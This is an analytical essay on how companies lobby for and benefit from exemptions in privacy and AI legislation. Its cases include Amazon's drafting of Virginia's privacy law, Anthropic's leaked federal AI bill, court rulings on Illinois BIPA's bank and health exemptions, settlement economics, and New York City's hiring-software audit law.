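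Marsden was already an ally. An Amazon document from 2014 listed him as a priority, and he had sponsored an earlier Amazon-drafted bill on delivery robots. Amazon also referred him to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom it described as a "neutral resource". Amazon had budgeted $100,000 for the forum in 2018. Gray said that the think tank works independently and that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors. Amazon gave a friendly legislator a draft and someone to answer technical questions, which is close to what Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as help for allies predicts. Consumer advocates had no similar role. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said they learned of the bill shortly before it passed.

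Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. They would probably have grown even without a privacy bill, because Amazon had other business in the state. It chose Virginia for its second headquarters, for which the legislature approved $750 million in incentives, and it runs one of its largest groups of data centres there.

At the Senate hearing on Washington's 2017 biometric law, trade groups opposed the bill, and Amazon never took a public position on it. But emails that Reuters obtained through public-records requests show that lobbyists from Amazon and other firms had persuaded lawmakers to insert alternative wording, often verbatim. In an internal update that year, Amazon's policy team reported negotiating "favorable changes", so that the law would have "little, if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices". Representative Jeff Morris, the sponsor,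 may still have wanted a law about marketing, but the emails show that the narrowing wasn't only his idea.

Amazon replied that the premise of the story was flawed and that the reporters had drawn wrong conclusions from early, incomplete drafts. It said it had opposed "poorly crafted" state bills, partly because it preferred a national law. When asked which federal bill it had supported, Amazon named none. It didn't comment on having drafted the Virginia bill, but said it supported the law because it gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers' data.

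Internal documents have their own bias, because lobbyists write them for their bosses. Amazon graded its policy staff partly on recorded contacts with politicians, and the staff had good reason to claim victories. In 2017 an Amazon manager sent the Illinois governor's chief of staff a trade group's letter opposing a bill on location tracking and warning of lost investment and jobs. Governor Bruce Rauner vetoed the bill, citing job losses. Amazon's team then reported internally that "we defeated" the bill. Rauner, a Republican, might well have vetoed it anyway.

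### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes it, the government could block a model's release or use only under narrow conditions:

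- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must go to a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

A chatbot whose medical advice killed thousands of people would not meet the second condition, although other laws might cover it. The court would also decide every question without deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to weigh the harm blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of *not* blocking it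 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim found its preemption of state law mostly similar to that in the version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, except that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

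This would have reduced frontier developers' duties without exempting a named industry or size of company. Their state obligations in California, New York and Illinois would have ended, and only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could have set stricter standards for evaluators or models. Evaluators would have certified themselves, and the labs could have paid them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

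On 16 September, a month before the leak, safety and consumer groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for nearly the opposite. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and they wanted states to be free to add their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Both sides were lobbying on the same legislation, but only the groups' request was public.

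Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas from the company's published framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In his reply, which appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the harm thresholds came straight from California law and that the power to halt a model needs guarding against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and compared the court process to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law a judge can grant a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Anthropic's fear of abuse had some basis, since even Hashim, a critic, wrote that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

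According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7 that the team had gone beyond the work he intended. He admitted that the clause on state laws was too broad and that the text looked like a finished bill when it wasn't one. He also said he had never read the text.

The clause on state laws, or at least its breadth, may therefore have been a drafting mistake. The limits on blocking a model were probably deliberate, because they fit an objection that Anthropic reportedly raised. Sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models, and that the disagreement had put a nearly finished Senate bill on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

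### What the wider studies found

A leak covers one company, but in April 2021 reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, looked for a pattern across more than 20 states by reading bills, committee testimony and lobbying records. They found 14 states with privacy bills built on the same framework as Virginia's or a weaker one, according to *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*.

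A follow-up a year later covered 31 states and found 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms active for the technology industry since 2021, including 23 in Utah, according to IAPP's summary, *Big Tech deploys lobbyists to states considering consumer privacy legislation*. TechNet, a trade group, had testified or sent written comments in at least ten states, more than any other organisation. The Markup listed the industry's main requests as a ban on private lawsuits, a narrow definition of "selling" data, and a rule allowing data collection unless consumers opt out.

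These numbers are good evidence of a coordinated campaign for a particular kind of law, but weaker evidence about exemptions. The three requests narrow the law for every company it covers. The 14 states had bills rather than laws, and a legislator may have copied Virginia's text without being lobbied. A registered lobbyist may also spend most of the year on other issues, such as taxes.

Zeng and colleagues examined seven states more closely: Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Alaska, Utah, Montana and Maine. They watched hearings, read testimony and compared lobbying spending before and after a privacy bill appeared. Some of the percentage increases they found started from very small amounts. Microsoft's spending in Montana, for example, rose by 19,000%, from about $210 to $40,000. In Washington State, Amazon's spending rose by 547% to $2.3 million in 2019, the year of a failed privacy bill.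 But Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters there and many other reasons to lobby.

The study's bigger weakness is that almost any outcome can count as an industry victory. Alaska's bill died, and the study concludes that the technology industry can win "even without passing a bill". In Maine two rival bills died. The case study attributes this to an industry tactic, while the conclusion cites Maine as a place where lawmakers saw through the industry. Either reading could be right, but a win tells us little if almost any outcome would count as one. The study is more useful for its details, such as who sat beside a sponsor and who supplied the text.

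Software can also search bills for copied text. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million state bills with known model bills. They found more than 10,000 that were almost entirely copied, over 2,100 of which had become law. This method needs a model text to compare with, so it works for groups that publish their model bills. It would miss a draft that a lobbyist hands to a senator in private, as in Virginia. If another state later copied Virginia's statute, the software would trace that bill to Virginia and not to Amazon.

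Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers discuss), 13 described direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Lobbying filings mostly cover direct advocacy. The interviews can't show how often any of these methods succeeds, because the experts gave their impressions and the researchers did not trace particular clauses through a legislature.

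### One set of filings from Maine

Maine's disclosure rules are better than most. A company that hires lobbyists must report which bills they worked on and how much it spent each month. According to Zeng and colleagues, Meta reported $20,400 from January to April 2024 and disclosed only two bills, LD 1977 and LD 1973, so the spending can be linked to a subject, which is unusual. Their study also provides some of what the filings omit.

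LD 1977 would have limited companies to the data they needed and let people sue. LD 1973 followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter worked with its sponsor, Senator Lisa Keim, on the first draft. The filings give one total for both bills, so they don't show how much Meta spent opposing LD 1977 and how much it spent supporting LD 1973. The total also leaves out the drafting, because it starts in January 2024 and the committee had already heard testimony on the bills in October 2023. The state released its 2023 data only on request.

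Meta also belongs to the State Privacy and Security Coalition, which spent $44,216.66 over seven months on the same two bills, more than twice Meta's own total. That spending is listed under the coalition's name, so a search for Meta alone would miss it, and adding the two totals might count Meta's contribution twice.

Written testimony is a much better source on exemptions than the filings, which don't mention them. The Maine Bankers Association, State Farm, the American Council of Life Insurers, a debt collectors' association and a consumer health products association all argued that LD 1977 should exempt industries already covered by federal laws such as GLBA and HIPAA. Their requests had no effect on any statute, since neither Maine bill passed. Nobody has found a similar request for the bank exemption in Illinois.

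California's and New York's lobbying filings on the frontier AI bills are less informative than Maine's because they don't include the company's position. A company that wanted to defeat SB 1047 would list the same bill number as one that was rewriting it.

Amodei has since described work on SB 1047 that a lobbying record might show only as a bill number. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of the letter that proposed amendments, and called the governor. He said he did this because the bill faced an almost certain veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The governor still vetoed it.

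| Case | What the public could see at the time | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's biometric law, 2017 | Trade groups opposed the bill at a hearing | Lawmakers inserted wording from Amazon and other firms (emails) |
| Virginia's privacy law, 2021 | Amazon testified in support | Amazon drafted the bill (sponsor's confirmation) |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic's letters | Amodei wrote alternative structures for the bill (his own account) |
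| Anthropic's federal draft, 2026 | Its published policy framework | The full bill text (leak) |

Federal lobbying reports would not have revealed the 2026 draft. Under the reporting instructions, lobbyists list a bill number, and an unpublished draft has none. Anthropic's report for July to September was not due until October 20, four days after Politico published the draft.

### From lobbying to an exemption

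**Spending and influence.** In Connecticut, Google, Amazon and Meta together spent about $483,000 on lobbying in 2021–22, according to Zeng and colleagues. The State Privacy and Security Coalition spent $4,055.50. Yet Senator James Maroney named the coalition's Andrew Kingman when he explained how he had arrived at the final wording of the state's privacy law. Google, Amazon and Meta are all members of the coalition, so its small budget understates the money behind it. Still, ranking these organisations by spending would have put the one with a documented role last. In Congress, Meta spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Meta may also have drafted bills, but no such drafts have leaked.

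Some lobbying fails. California passed its 2018 privacy law over Amazon's opposition, and a former employee told Reuters that the company considered this a major failure. Amazon put Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa in the top tier of its list of politicians to cultivate, but he later co-wrote a bill to stop companies like Amazon from favouring their own products. In Montana, Kingman privately urged the sponsor of a privacy bill to drop the Connecticut model, but the sponsor largely refused. Anyone who starts from enacted exemptions and looks back for lobbyists will find them, but will miss the cases in which lobbyists got nothing.

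**Exemptions without a filing.** According to *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022), Utah's privacy law began with a phone call in late 2019, when a constituent who represented California technology companies told State Senator Kirk Cullimore that they wanted "some bright lines". Utah doesn't require lobbyists to report spending, and a lobbying register may well have no trace of a call like that. Some limits on a law's scope may have had no industry sponsor. Senator Scott Wiener credited the governor's working group when he extended SB 53 to the largest AI companies in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). That explains the bill's focus on the biggest developers, but not the later rise in the revenue threshold to $500 million, which the legislature's own analysis attributes to opponents' concerns.

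A total for "AI industry lobbying" adds up money that partly cancels out, because companies and investors in the industry spend on opposite sides. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ban on state AI laws. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft that would have overridden some of those laws. Cimino says Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a strong federal standard, which is a consistent position even if the draft fell short of it. But federal filings don't record positions, so both efforts could appear as lobbying on AI and state law. Amodei has also said that Anthropic funds a counterweight to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and opposed to strict state rules.

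A donation to a legislator who then helps the donor could be a payment for that help, or it could be support for someone who already agreed. In 2021, Tom Umberg, chair of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, suggested that Assemblyman Jordan Cunningham withdraw a bill on voice recordings that had passed the Assembly 63 to 0. Amazon had given Umberg $9,200 since 2018. Umberg said that donations had no bearing on his decisions and that, given committee members' concerns, the bill was more likely to pass the next year. Nothing in the records contradicts him. The sum is small for a state campaign, and the unanimous vote suggests that the bill's trouble began in the committee rather than among legislators generally.

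The same bill shows how a filing can help a reader who knows what to look for. A witness argued against the bill on behalf of disabled people, and in late July Amazon's quarterly report disclosed a $30,000 payment to his marketing firm. Debra Ruh, who runs the firm, at first told Reuters that she had never worked with Amazon, then later apologised. She said she had long opposed the bill. Amazon's report didn't link the payment to the testimony, so reporters had to make the connection.

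## Court rulings on how far exemptions reach

BIPA's bank exemption is one sentence long, and Illinois hasn't changed it since 2008. The act does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution that is "subject to" GLBA's privacy title, or to such an institution's affiliates. Since 2020 judges have followed references from one law to another and applied that sentence to universities that scanned students' faces and to companies that recognise callers by their voices.

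### The chain of definitions

BIPA doesn't define "financial institution", so federal judges took the definition from GLBA. GLBA's privacy title covers any institution "the business of which is engaging in financial activities". It refers to the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which limits the businesses that a bank's owner may run, for a list of those activities. The list includes lending, insurance, investment advice and any activity that the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, has found to be closely related to banking. The Board's rule on such activities includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions".

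A company that verifies callers' identities can therefore be a financial institution under BIPA, an Illinois privacy law. The Federal Reserve's list of businesses that banking groups may enter includes identity checks in the same item as certifying digital signatures. That rule was several years old when Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, so a legislator who followed every reference could have found it, but nothing in the floor debate suggests that anyone did.

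Under GLBA's regulations, many companies that aren't banks also count as financial institutions if they are "significantly engaged" in financial activities. In *Patterson v. Respondus, Inc.* (2022), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the Northern District of Illinois concluded that "significantly" means something less than "primarily", so a university whose main business is teaching can qualify.

### A fingerprint company fails to qualify

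*Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) reports that the first court to examine the exemption refused to apply it. In *Stauffer v. Innovative Heights Fairview Heights, LLC* (2020), in the Southern District of Illinois, an employee who clocked in with her fingerprint sued her employer and Pathfinder, the software company that ran the fingerprint system. Pathfinder asked the judge to dismiss the claims at the pleading stage, before the two sides had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge must accept the facts in the complaint as true.

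Pathfinder argued both that BIPA was unconstitutional because it arbitrarily exempted "the entire financial industry" and that Pathfinder itself belonged to that industry. Judge Mark Beatty rejected the two arguments. Pathfinder described itself as a leader in entertainment software, and a statement from its finance chief didn't show that GLBA applied to the company.

The constitutional claim relied on Illinois's ban on laws that arbitrarily favour one group, but a judge can uphold a distinction for any conceivable good reason. Beatty accepted two such reasons for the exemption. The exempt institutions already had to obey "another law similar to BIPA", and legislators might have feared that federal law would override BIPA if it covered those institutions.

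Both reasons came from the employee's lawyers, who were defending BIPA against Pathfinder. Two years later, judges used the same reasons against students to justify reading the exemption broadly. Neither is a finding about what legislators thought in 2008. The fear of federal override also seems overstated, since GLBA lets states give consumers stronger protection.

### Universities that lend

During the pandemic, Illinois universities made students take exams remotely with online proctoring tools. Several used Respondus Monitor, which checks a student's identity by scanning their face through a webcam. Students sued under BIPA, and the universities argued that they were financial institutions because they lent money to students.

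| University | Date of ruling | Result | What the university relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmhurst (state court) | November 2021 | Exempt | Involvement in student aid |
| Northwestern | February 2022 | Exempt | Government documents on student aid |
| Bradley | March 2022 | Exempt | Part in federal student aid |
| Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) | July 2022 | Case continued | Part in federal student aid |
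| Lewis | October 2022 | Case continued | Part in federal student aid |
| DePaul | November 2022 | Exempt | Part in federal student aid, and direct loans |

The judges agreed that a university is exempt if it lends enough, but they disagreed about how to prove it. In *Fee v. Illinois Institute of Technology* (2022), in the Northern District of Illinois, Judge Andrea Wood wanted to know whether IIT itself made loans and how many of its students received federal aid. Judge Pallmeyer had similar doubts about Lewis University, where 98% of students receive financial aid. She wrote that the facts showed, at most, that Lewis helped its students borrow from someone else. Goodwin's *Banking on an Exemption* (2023) groups *Harvey v. Resurrection University* (2022) with these cases, as one that depended on a question of fact.

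DePaul won *Powell v. DePaul University* (2022) in the Northern District of Illinois three weeks after the ruling against Lewis. The student admitted that public documents confirmed the university "engages in student aid and lending funds". He argued that DePaul's business was still education, but Judge Robert Gettleman thought the loans were enough for the exemption to apply.

A student's right to refuse a face scan therefore depended on whether the university lent its own money to students. If two universities use the same proctoring software, the one that lends its own money to many students needs no consent for the scans, while the one whose students borrow only from the federal government probably does. A legislator would be unlikely to choose this test for a law about biometrics.

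In *Doe v. Northwestern University* (FindLaw), the student cited a 2008 remark by the House sponsor, Kathleen Ryg, about "banks that are covered under Federal Law". Judge Joan Lefkow declined to consult the debate because she found the statute's wording clear and read it as covering any financial institution. Pallmeyer did consider the remark, but she emphasised the words "covered under Federal Law", which she took to suggest that BIPA should not apply where GLBA does. Her reading is possible, but legislators who heard Ryg would probably not have thought of universities.

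The students also warned that the exemption could cover most large companies. GLBA's rules count a retailer as a financial institution if it issues its own credit card directly to consumers. Patterson's lawyers listed several dozen companies with branded cards, including Costco, Ford, Apple and Marriott. Pallmeyer replied that scores of other companies offered no such card. Wood noted that the rules leave out shops that only accept cards issued by others or occasionally let customers defer payment. The list probably overstated the problem, because banks issue many branded cards on retailers' behalf. But a chain of grocery stores or gas stations, both of which BIPA's findings mention, could be exempt if it issued its own card.

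### Vendors that recognise voices

A vendor that scans faces or voices for a bank can claim the exemption by arguing either that the bank's exemption protects it too or that it is a financial institution itself. Jumio, which checked selfies for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, made the first argument. It said that applying BIPA to its software, which was built into Binance's app, would mean applying the act to Binance "in any manner". In February 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the National Law Review (2023). The judge found that Jumio hadn't proved that Binance was a financial institution, and that even if it was, an order against Jumio might not require Binance to do anything.

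In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit exempted Pindrop as a financial institution. Illinois residents had phoned the financial company John Hancock about their retirement accounts. Amazon's call system handled the calls, and Pindrop checked some callers against their voiceprints. The court said it was "not immediately apparent" that Pindrop was a financial institution, but it reached that conclusion by following a chain of definitions to the Federal Reserve's rule. The callers had conceded that Pindrop authenticated people who were making financial transactions.

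Amazon won the same case for a different reason. BIPA applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and Amazon had received the calls on servers in Virginia.

On August 28, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reached the same result in *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Norma Cisneros was a customer of Charles Schwab, a stockbroker that used Nuance's software to recognise callers. Schwab was exempt, so Cisneros sued only Nuance. Judge Frank Easterbrook relied on the Third Circuit's reasoning and noted that a ruling for Cisneros would make two federal appeals courts disagree on a question of Illinois law, which he called "not an attractive prospect".

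Easterbrook exempted Nuance only "to the extent" that it authenticates Schwab's customers in financial transactions, so Nuance could still have to comply with BIPA when it works for a hospital or a shop. The Federal Reserve's rule also mentions *nonfinancial* transactions, so on a literal reading a company that scans faces at a gym door might count as a financial institution. The statute doesn't contain Easterbrook's limit and exempts a whole institution "in any manner". In effect, he treated an entity-level exemption as one for a particular activity. The Third Circuit wrote, without this limit, that Pindrop "is exempt from BIPA".

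Pindrop's *Good AI vs Bad AI* gives a practical reason to exempt these vendors. It argues that consent can't work against voice fraud because a fraudster will never agree to the check. A bank could ask its real customers for consent when they open an account, but that wouldn't help with a stranger impersonating one of them. Texas and Washington have security exemptions in their statutes, while Illinois courts supplied part of one through a banking rule.

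Illinois courts could still disagree. The two appeals courts were predicting how the state's Supreme Court would read an Illinois law, and their predictions don't bind that court. In 2022 both Wood and Pallmeyer noted that no Illinois appellate court had ruled on the clause.

### The health exemption

BIPA's health exemption covers information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and, separately, information collected, used or stored for health care treatment, payment or operations "under" HIPAA.

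In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court broadly interpreted the health care exemption in the state's biometric privacy law. Nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets argued that the exemption was about patients' data. The court held that the second half of the exemption could cover staff too. But the ruling applies only to scans tied to treatment, payment or operations as HIPAA defines them, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reins In BIPA Exposure*. It may not cover a hospital's time clock.

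Gunnar Optiks sells glasses that it advertises as relief for eye strain from screens, and its website scanned shoppers' faces to show them how the frames would look. When a shopper sued in state court, Gunnar argued that the exemption applied because its customers were patients in a health care setting. The Appellate Court of Illinois rejected this in *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (2024) because an online shop isn't a health care setting. In a separate federal case, Gunnar relied on the exemption's second half and persuaded the trial judge to dismiss the claims.

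The Seventh Circuit revived that federal case, *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks*, on July 10, 2026. Judge Easterbrook called the scanning tool "aesthetic, not medical", according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. The ruling depended on the scan's purpose, so any health benefit from the glasses mattered little. He also reasoned that a company must comply with HIPAA to collect data "under" it, and nothing in the complaint showed that Gunnar did. Gunnar can still try to prove its case with evidence.

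Seven weeks later, in *Cisneros*, the same judge exempted Nuance without asking whether it complied with GLBA. The wording of the two clauses explains part of the difference, because a company can be "subject to" a law it breaks, but it is harder to argue that it collects data "under" a law it ignores. The facts also differed, since nobody disputed that Nuance authenticated Schwab's customers, while Gunnar had yet to show that its scans had any medical purpose.

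### What the other law requires

Judges have repeatedly answered objections to the bank exemption by pointing out that exempt institutions are still subject to GLBA. Beatty called GLBA "similar to BIPA" in *Stauffer*, and Lefkow wrote that Northwestern remained subject to GLBA's "privacy scheme". GLBA does apply to these institutions, but it does not require a company to get consent before taking a voiceprint.

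GLBA often limits sharing by letting customers opt out, whereas BIPA requires a company to get a signed release before it collects biometric data. A Schwab customer who objects to voice recognition therefore has no right under either law to be asked first, and GLBA gives people no right to sue.

GLBA requires even less of universities, because a university that complies with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, counts as complying with GLBA's privacy rule. The Northwestern student argued that FERPA's protections weren't equivalent to BIPA's. Lefkow answered that the exemption's plain wording still applied. In the IIT case, Wood pointed out that universities under GLBA must still follow its separate data security rules.

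The answer is weakest for vendors. GLBA's privacy notices go to an institution's own consumers, and under the federal privacy rule a bank's customer does not become a vendor's consumer merely because the vendor works for the bank. Nuance would therefore probably owe Cisneros no GLBA notice, though the rule limits how a vendor can reuse customer data it receives from a bank. Neither appeals court discussed which GLBA duties the exempt vendor had.

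By contrast, the health exemption refers to a law that regulates consent. Easterbrook noted in *Clements* that HIPAA imposes "numerous requirements of consent and confidentiality", according to FindLaw. Those rules differ from BIPA's, but a company that must prove it follows them can't use the exemption to avoid both laws.

### Drafting by cross-reference

Referring to another law saves a legislature from writing its own definition and helps avoid overlapping duties. Wood defended this approach, writing that the legislature had deliberately referred to both GLBA and its regulations and could amend the exemption if the result proved untenable. Her point about amendment is weaker in practice, because universities and voice-recognition companies now have a reason to oppose any change.

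A cross-reference also gives control over part of a law to people who aren't thinking about its subject. In 2010 Congress moved most of the power to write GLBA's privacy rules from the FTC to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Pallmeyer noticed that several courts had missed this and relied on an FTC rule that no longer covered universities. The Bureau had copied the old wording, so the mistake probably changed nothing. If the Bureau had written a narrower definition, students might have gained a right to refuse face scans without any vote in Illinois. The Federal Reserve could likewise widen the exemption by adding an activity to its list, if judges read BIPA's reference as covering later changes.

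A voice-recognition vendor could also use the *Cisneros* reasoning in Washington or Virginia, whose laws refer to GLBA in a similar way. Few judges are likely to hear that argument, because neither law lets consumers sue.

A data-level exemption would have solved only part of this problem. It would have covered a university's loan records and left its exam scans under BIPA. But the voiceprint of a Schwab customer who phones about an account is probably customer data under GLBA, so Schwab and Nuance might still have been able to collect it without consent. To prevent that, Illinois would have had to exempt companies only from duties that GLBA already imposes, such as data security, and keep the consent rule for everyone.

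## What exemptions cost: settlements, compliance studies and enforcement

The voice-authentication rulings ended the lawsuits against Pindrop and Nuance. Adding up the damages the two companies avoided would measure only what they gained from the bank exemption, not what it cost.

An exempt company saves what it would have spent on compliance and damages. The public loses protection from the fraud, unwanted sharing and false accusations that the law would have prevented. Society also saves the real cost of compliance, such as forms, audits and lawyers' hours. An exemption is worth having if that saving is worth more than the lost protection. The company's own gain mostly explains how hard it will lobby.

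### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 customers are certain to win a BIPA suit against a company that recorded their voiceprints without consent. BIPA awards each customer a fixed $1,000 or $5,000, so an exemption that ends the suit would save the company $100 million to $500 million.

That money is a transfer, because the customers lose exactly what the company keeps. It also isn't an estimate of harm, because BIPA's damages section, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, offers the fixed sum or the person's actual damages, "whichever is greater", so someone who lost nothing still gets $1,000. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

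An exemption's cost to society is the harm the rules would have prevented minus the cost of complying with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that BIPA's rules on consent, security and deletion would have prevented $300,000 of fraud a year and cost the company $200,000 a year to follow. The exemption then leaves society $100,000 a year worse off. If compliance had cost $400,000 a year, the same exemption would have left society $100,000 a year better off. The $100 million in damages doesn't enter either calculation.

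An exemption's value to the company depends on whether it has already broken the law. Before the company collects any voiceprints, an exemption is worth at most the $200,000 a year it would cost to comply, because complying avoids all the damages. Once the company has broken the law, the exemption is worth the damages it expects to pay. The Illinois banks got their clause in 2008, when it saved them from having to use a consent form. Facebook wanted its clause in 2016, after it had already scanned millions of faces.

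The limit on the early value does not apply when a company can't comply without giving up the product. For example, software that finds faces in uploaded photos also scans people who have no account and have never agreed to be scanned.

### What the photograph exclusion would have been worth

Facebook settled the Illinois case over its photo software for $650 million in 2020, and more than a million people received roughly $400 each, according to *Illinois Senate advances changes to state's biometric privacy law* (Meisel, 2024). If the 2016 photograph amendment had passed and ended the case, Facebook would have saved about $650 million plus its legal costs.

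A judge might have refused to apply the amendment to scans Facebook had already made. If the odds of that were even, the amendment would have been worth about $325 million to Facebook, plus the value of continuing to use its face recognition software in Illinois. Facebook shut down the system in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion face templates, though it also faced pressure from regulators elsewhere.

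Other companies would have gained too. Lopez and Hasan list settlements of $100 million by Google in 2022 and $92 million by TikTok's parent company in 2021. With Facebook's, the total is $842 million. The TikTok case concerned faces and voices in videos, so the 2016 text might not have exempted all of the data involved, but the 2018 text also excluded data generated from video and audio. The TikTok settlement also resolved other privacy claims.

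These figures don't measure what the people in the photos would have lost. At $400 each, the $650 million settlement could have paid at most 1.6 million of the more than six million users in the case, and the rest got nothing. The judge awarded $97.5 million of the settlement to the lawyers. Their work is a real cost of the lawsuit, while the payments to users are a transfer.

Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, collected more. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in July 2024, about $45 for each Texan. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025, in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. The money went to the state, not to the people whose faces the companies had scanned. Texas also went well over a decade without suing anyone under its biometric law, so a company that broke the law in those years faced about as much risk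 as an exempt one.

### Rights that bank customers lack

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data* (2024) compares the 18 general privacy laws that states passed between January 2018 and July 2024. All 18 exempt data covered by GLBA, and the 17 other than California's also exempt financial institutions. The 17 include Oregon's and Minnesota's laws, which exempt fewer kinds of lender. The count of states that also exempt affiliates is less reliable, because the report's text gives 15 and its table marks 13.

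| Right or duty in state law | States, of 18 | What GLBA offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| See the data a company holds | 18 | No such right |
| Have it deleted | 18 | No such right |
| Move it to another company | 18 | No such right |
| Correct errors | 16 | No such right |
| Consent before a company uses sensitive data | 15 | A chance to opt out of some sharing |
| Get a privacy notice | 18 | A similar notice |
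| Have the company check its security | Most | A similar duty |

Under GLBA, a customer who objects to data sharing must tell each financial institution separately. Even then, the institution can share the data with its affiliates and, under several exceptions, with outside companies, for example to market the institution's own products.

The bureau's evidence that people care about this comes mostly from surveys. In one from 2021, 94% of respondents said they would not like their bank to give other companies access to personal data for marketing. Only 20% had read most or all of their main institution's privacy policy. People often tell pollsters that they value privacy and then give their data away for a small discount, so the 94% may overstate the loss. The bureau also cited a survey in which four in five people didn't know that financial apps gather their data through third parties. The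 Clearing House, which published that survey, is owned by large banks that compete with those apps.

There is better evidence that banks have found uses for the data. Chase and PayPal have both launched advertising businesses that let other companies reach customers based on what they buy, and some lenders that offer advances on wages collect up to 140 data points per person. But the bureau didn't count people harmed by an exemption or estimate the loss. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, said in the press release that "consumers lack fundamental protections for their financial privacy". The bureau's report is more careful and calls GLBA's protections important but limited.

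Connecticut and Montana recently brought many nonbank lenders under their privacy laws, which offers a way to measure how much the old exemption harmed those lenders' customers. If few customers ask to see or delete their data, the exemption harmed them less than the list of missing rights suggests. Many requests, or a drop in data sales compared with a neighbouring state, would suggest greater harm.

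### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and gender bias, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the tool picks 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

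The city narrowed the definition of such a tool twice. A 2020 bill covered any statistical system that automatically filtered candidates. The law that passed in 2021 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase that Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, connects with how companies avoid publishing audits. Then the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote a rule explaining the phrase. Under the 2023 rule, an employer had to use the software's score in one of these ways:

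- as the only factor;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An early draft of the rule used the phrase "overrule or modify", which would have covered many more employers. Under the final wording, an employer that gives the software's score 49% of the weight and a recruiter's impression 51% can argue that it has no such tool, and nobody outside the company can see the weights. Colorado's 2024 act, which has a broader test, would have covered such an employer.

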